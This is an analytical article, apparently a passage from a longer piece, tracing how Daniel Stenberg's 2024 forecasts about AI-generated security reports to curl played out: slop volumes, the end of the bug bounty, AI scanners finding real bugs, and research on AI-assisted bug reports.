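The case for CAPTCHAs depends on whether automated programs were sending the reports. A Slashdot reader called Rei looked at three curl reports cited in the coverage, including the two from Stenberg's post, and concluded that people had sent all of them with a chatbot's help. One clue was that hackers_ lapsed into broken English. A person can solve a CAPTCHA and then paste in whatever the chatbot wrote. Larson himself told IT Brew, in *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects*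 (2025), that he didn't think there were many "feasible, scalable technological solutions".

Rei also suspected that maintainers were getting a skewed picture of AI-written reports. Maintainers fix a real bug without arguing and may never learn that AI was involved in reporting it, so they discover the AI only when a claim is false and they start asking questions. This is a reasonable caution about Stenberg's remark that he had yet to see good examples of AI finding security problems, but it does not affect his complaint about the time false reports take.

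Larson later extended the argument to the length of reports in *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*. He describes reports as long as a blog post, with more than five headings, that present each flaw as worthy of its own domain name. Several maintainers had told him that long reports took up too much of their time, whether an LLM or an overly thorough person had written them. On this view, excessive polish takes up maintainers' time even when the vulnerability is real.

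By 2025, people were citing Stenberg's post for two different reasons. When curl tightened its rules in May, heise recalled in *cURL maintainer* that the post, a complaint about AI reports, had caused a stir. Willison, a programmer who blogs about LLMs, returned to it after AI-assisted tools found real bugs in curl. He found this especially notable because Stenberg had been so outspoken about junk reports. He also quoted the post's sentence about adding a human check, which Santo had read out in the first week.

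## How the post's forecasts turned out at curl

Near the end of the January 2024 post, Stenberg wrote that he strongly suspected curl would receive more LLM-made rubbish. He thought maintainers might learn to recognise AI-written text and dismiss reports because of it. He was convinced that there would be AI tools that could find security problems at least part of the time. He also suspected that a small human check would greatly improve the results of any such tool, and that this would stay true for a long time.

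### More false reports

Little changed in the year after the post. In 2024, about 15% of curl's security reports still described real vulnerabilities. According to *Death by a thousand slops*, that share fell to about 5% in the first half of 2025, and AI slop made up about 20% of submissions, more than ever before.

The slop that Stenberg could identify doesn't explain the whole drop in the confirmed rate. Excluding it raises the rate only from 5% to 6.25% (5 genuine reports in every 80 submissions instead of 5 in every 100). Stenberg wrote that curl was also getting more "human slop", which he often suspected AI had produced too, and this may account for much of the rest of the drop. But the number of genuine reports had also fallen. At about two submissions a week, curl had received about fifty by early July. Two or three were real, compared with the seven or eight expected at the old rate.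 An increase in false reports wouldn't by itself reduce the number of real ones, so the fall either had another cause or was due to chance, which is quite possible with such small numbers.

The number of reports grew mainly during 2025. The 415 reports in the January 2024 post average about 1.7 a week, a little below the two a week of early 2025. By September 2025, curl was getting three or four a week, as Stenberg wrote that month. A plan on curl's website that August described "a rather intense flood of rubbish" and proposed leaving HackerOne first, then dropping the rewards if that didn't help enough. Curl did both at once. It ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, which Stenberg described on his blog as "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

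By then fewer than 5% of reports were confirmed. Stenberg said in a keynote at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, that one report in six used to be real, but that it was now more like one in 20 or 30. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that Stenberg thought people were sending the reports for the money. curl's top reward had risen to $10,000, and he thought this was why people labeled every report critical.

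Stenberg was right that more rubbish would come. After he began to complain loudly about what curl was receiving, many other projects told him they had the same problem, and one member of the FOSDEM audience reported a 600% increase at a project that had never offered a bounty.

### Recognising AI-written reports

At FOSDEM, Stenberg listed the signs of an AI-written report. It is too polite, in perfect English, and far too long. The title capitalises every word, and each paragraph has three bullet points. If he asks a question, the sender apologises and tells him he is absolutely right.

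In May 2025, someone reported an exploit in curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that web browsers use. The report included a proof of concept and the output of a debugging session, but the function it named did not exist and the session was made up. Stenberg said he "wasted far too much time" on it because he was still a little inexperienced.

People kept sending slop even though curl could recognise it. That same month, curl began asking every reporter whether they had used AI, and warned that a yes would lead to further questions. This worked for three or four reports. Then people stopped admitting it, because doing so only made things harder for them and the team couldn't check whether a denial was true. Banned users could open new accounts. Stenberg said public shaming worked to some degree, but not well enough. Embarrassed senders could presumably switch accounts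 just as easily.

AI-written text later stopped being a useful way to tell bad reports from real ones. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that by October 2026 curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, and that AI had played some part in every one. He can still generally recognize AI use from a report's language and length. But if the team dismissed reports on that basis, as he had expected in 2024, it would now reject every real vulnerability too.

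People who use AI to translate have therefore avoided the blanket dismissals Stenberg feared, but they may find it awkward that curl now asks reporters to explain problems in their "own human voice".

### Tools that work

In May 2025, sixteen months after the post, Stenberg wrote that curl had still not seen a single valid security report made with AI help. That autumn, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent him a long list of possible problems found by AI-assisted code scanners. Stenberg called the findings "truly awesome" and soon fixed 22 bugs. Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, counted 49 completed code changes that credited the list. Most of the bugs were small, and Stenberg thought that one or two might be security flaws. The list therefore showed that AI tools could find real defects in curl, but not that they could find vulnerabilities.

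By the time of Stenberg's FOSDEM talk, AI tools had helped him find more than 100 bugs that compilers, older code analysers, fuzzing (feeding a program generated inputs until it fails) and human audits had missed. Some tools flagged comments that disagreed with the code beneath them, or code that departed from a protocol's specification. They could also check assumptions in curl's code about data from other libraries, which an ordinary analyser can't do because it reads only curl's own source. Stenberg said the patches that the tools proposed were never good.

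In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities and that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Because the confirmed share had also tripled, curl was receiving roughly six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities. The share of reports that described ordinary bugs had risen significantly too. He expected curl to publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026.

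The security company Aisle found many of them. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reported that its engineers had been running AI tools on curl's code for about a year. By October 2026, this had led to 35 published CVEs, more than any other group or individual had found in curl. Eight days later, in *ignore the slop*, he wrote that false AI reports had been practically gone since the spring. He no longer wanted to call AI-assisted reports slop because they were typically accurate.

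Few of these flaws were dangerous. In May 2026, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years had been of low or medium severity. The most recent high-severity one was the SOCKS5 flaw that curl published in October 2023 and that Bard's output had supposedly described. Even so, the post's forecast of "at least part of the time" turned out to be cautious.

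### The human check

Aisle's work best supports Stenberg's belief that AI tools do better with a human check. He credits its "detailed and accurate findings backed up by a team of skilled humans", and its employees have written several dozen changes to curl's code.

In November 2026, curl tried something closer to an AI tool working alone. A maintainer had enrolled the project in a free scanning service run by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. On 5 November, an automated email listed 45 reported vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, does not mention anyone at Anthropic reviewing the reports before they were sent. The curl team confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 reports described ordinary bugs, three described things that were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, recommending a patch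 that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

Five of the scan's 45 findings, or 11%, were security problems, which is below curl's average for 2026. But 41 of the 45, or 91%, identified something to fix. Among ordinary reports that year, the share was closer to 60%, including the roughly 43% of all reports that were plain bugs. The scan found defects well but was poor at judging which were security problems. Someone who knew curl could have sorted the findings before sending them. In 2024, by contrast, the check Stenberg wanted would have caught reports of overflows that could not happen.

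These results aren't a controlled comparison of Aisle with Anthropic. Stenberg doesn't say how many of Aisle's findings curl rejected, so there is no confirmed rate to compare with the 11%. Aisle had also spent a year removing flaws before Anthropic's scan began. Meanwhile, curl had become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability and now more often treats far-fetched problems as "just a bug", so some of the 36 might have received a CVE a year earlier.

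*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from 120,918 public bug reports filed for the Linux kernel and 100 randomly chosen popular GitHub projects between January 2024 and September 2026. One LLM classified the reports, a second repeated the work, and three people settled the disagreements. AI was involved, or suspected to be, in 3,000 reports. In 2,508 it had helped with a bug that a person had come across, in 396 it had found the bug itself, and in the remaining 96 maintainers only suspected AI.

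Of the AI-involved reports that maintainers ruled on, the share judged valid rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter. This fits Stenberg's account of improving tools, although the share left undecided also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Overall, AI-involved reports were about as likely to be valid as other reports from the same project and quarter.

Reports in which AI had helped to reproduce the bug had more than twice the odds of being valid (odds ratio 2.25), but using AI to write the report made no significant difference (1.05). AI-made reproducers still needed checking, since maintainers rejected eight of 34 (24%), compared with 5% of other reproducers.

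Liu and colleagues then tried a human check. They submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, after rerunning every test on the latest version and looking for misuse of the code under test. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not decided on 14. The check probably helped, but by less than Liu and colleagues suggest when they compare this 70% acceptance rate with 26% for AI-discovered bugs in their main sample. Maintainers had given no clear verdict on 62% of the bugs in that comparison group, and among decided reports the rates are 95% and 68%. Fuzzing also starts from an actual failure, and 73% of decided fuzzing reports in the main sample were valid without Liu and colleagues' check.

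### Why the slop stopped

When someone asked why the reports had improved so suddenly in March 2026, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had stopped paying for reports a month earlier.

On 4 February, four days after the bounty ended, Stenberg posted that early data indicated ending it "may not make much difference". But three weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he wrote that the "inflow tsunami" had dried up substantially. He was not sure why, because curl had moved security reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when it dropped the rewards, and senders might not have found the new address yet.

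GitHub was unsuitable because it emailed the full text of secret reports and gave the team no way to publish rejected ones. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. Reports soon arrived in greater numbers than ever, but the slop did not return. Leaving HackerOne therefore can't explain the drop in slop, which leaves better tools and the end of rewards as possible explanations. Those two changes happened too close together at curl to separate their effects.

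If better tools were the only reason slop faded, it should also have faded at programmes that kept paying, so those programmes provide a partial test. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, which paid between 100 and 31,337 dollars. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and expects to announce a new format in early 2027.

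Other paying programmes had similar trouble. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a HackerOne competitor, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. heise online's *Due to AI* reported that Nextcloud, which makes cloud software, suspended its payments because of illegitimate AI-generated reports. In June Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once because of unvalidated findings, according to Ticong (2026), *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*.

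This suggests that money mattered, but "not valid" is ambiguous. It may refer to an invented flaw or to a real bug that doesn't threaten security. By curl's standards, 40 of Anthropic's 45 findings were not valid vulnerabilities, yet 36 of those 40 were real bugs. Google did not separate the two in its October statement. According to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026), Google had warned in March about both hallucinated and low-impact bugs, so it was probably receiving some of each.

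There is also good evidence for Stenberg's explanation. In an informal poll on Mastodon, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, told him that they too were getting more and better reports. Those projects are unlikely to have all abolished their rewards that winter. Liu and colleagues also measured rising validity across their 101 projects, which suggests that the tools were responsible.

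Dropping the rewards and better tools probably both contributed, but they affected different people. Without rewards, people who wanted money and didn't care whether their claims were true no longer had a reason to write to curl. Stenberg had worried in 2025 that dropping the rewards would not stop people who sincerely believed they were helping. But better tools help those people send better reports, which could explain why the volume of reports recovered without the slop.

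### What is left of the cost argument

In January 2024, Stenberg argued that the better a false report looks, the longer it takes to discard. curl now gets few such reports. But Stenberg makes a similar claim about good reports in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), his slides for an October 2026 talk: "Higher quality reports take more time." Assessing an issue takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

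Liu and colleagues' data partly support this. In the first 30 days, comparable reports without AI received an average of two actions from maintainers, such as running a test or reading the code. When AI had helped with a bug that a person had found, maintainers took 0.46 more actions per report. Detailed reports of any origin led to fewer requests for information than sparse ones, but to more testing and investigation. Liu and colleagues did not count true and false reports separately here, so these results don't directly test what Stenberg said in 2024. Bugs that AI had discovered received fewer actions than usual, largely because most of those reports got no reply. curl promises every reporter an answer, so it can't save time that way.

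curl also has far more reports to answer. By May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, and Stenberg wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time in his life. In October about ten a day arrived for several days in a row, according to *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026. At 1.5 person-hours each, the low end of his 2025 estimate, ten reports a day take about 15 person-hours. Some reports are duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code.

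Since 26 October, curl has asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub and keeps only the more serious ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, does not expect the change to reduce the work per report, but he hopes that more people will share it. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have a fix.

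One part of triage has become easier because AI tools now often supply a working demonstration of the problem. Producing one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's job. A maintainer can run the demonstration, which makes it much better evidence than a tidy description or a pasted debugging session.

Most reports now lead to a fix, so Stenberg's 2024 complaint that the work achieved nothing no longer holds for them. The fixes may have little value, though, because AI tools try strange combinations of libcurl's many options and report behaviour that no user has ever run into. Of Anthropic's 45 findings, 41 were real problems, and eleven of those were still waiting for a fix in mid-November. Even so, Stenberg wrote that curl could reasonably reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.
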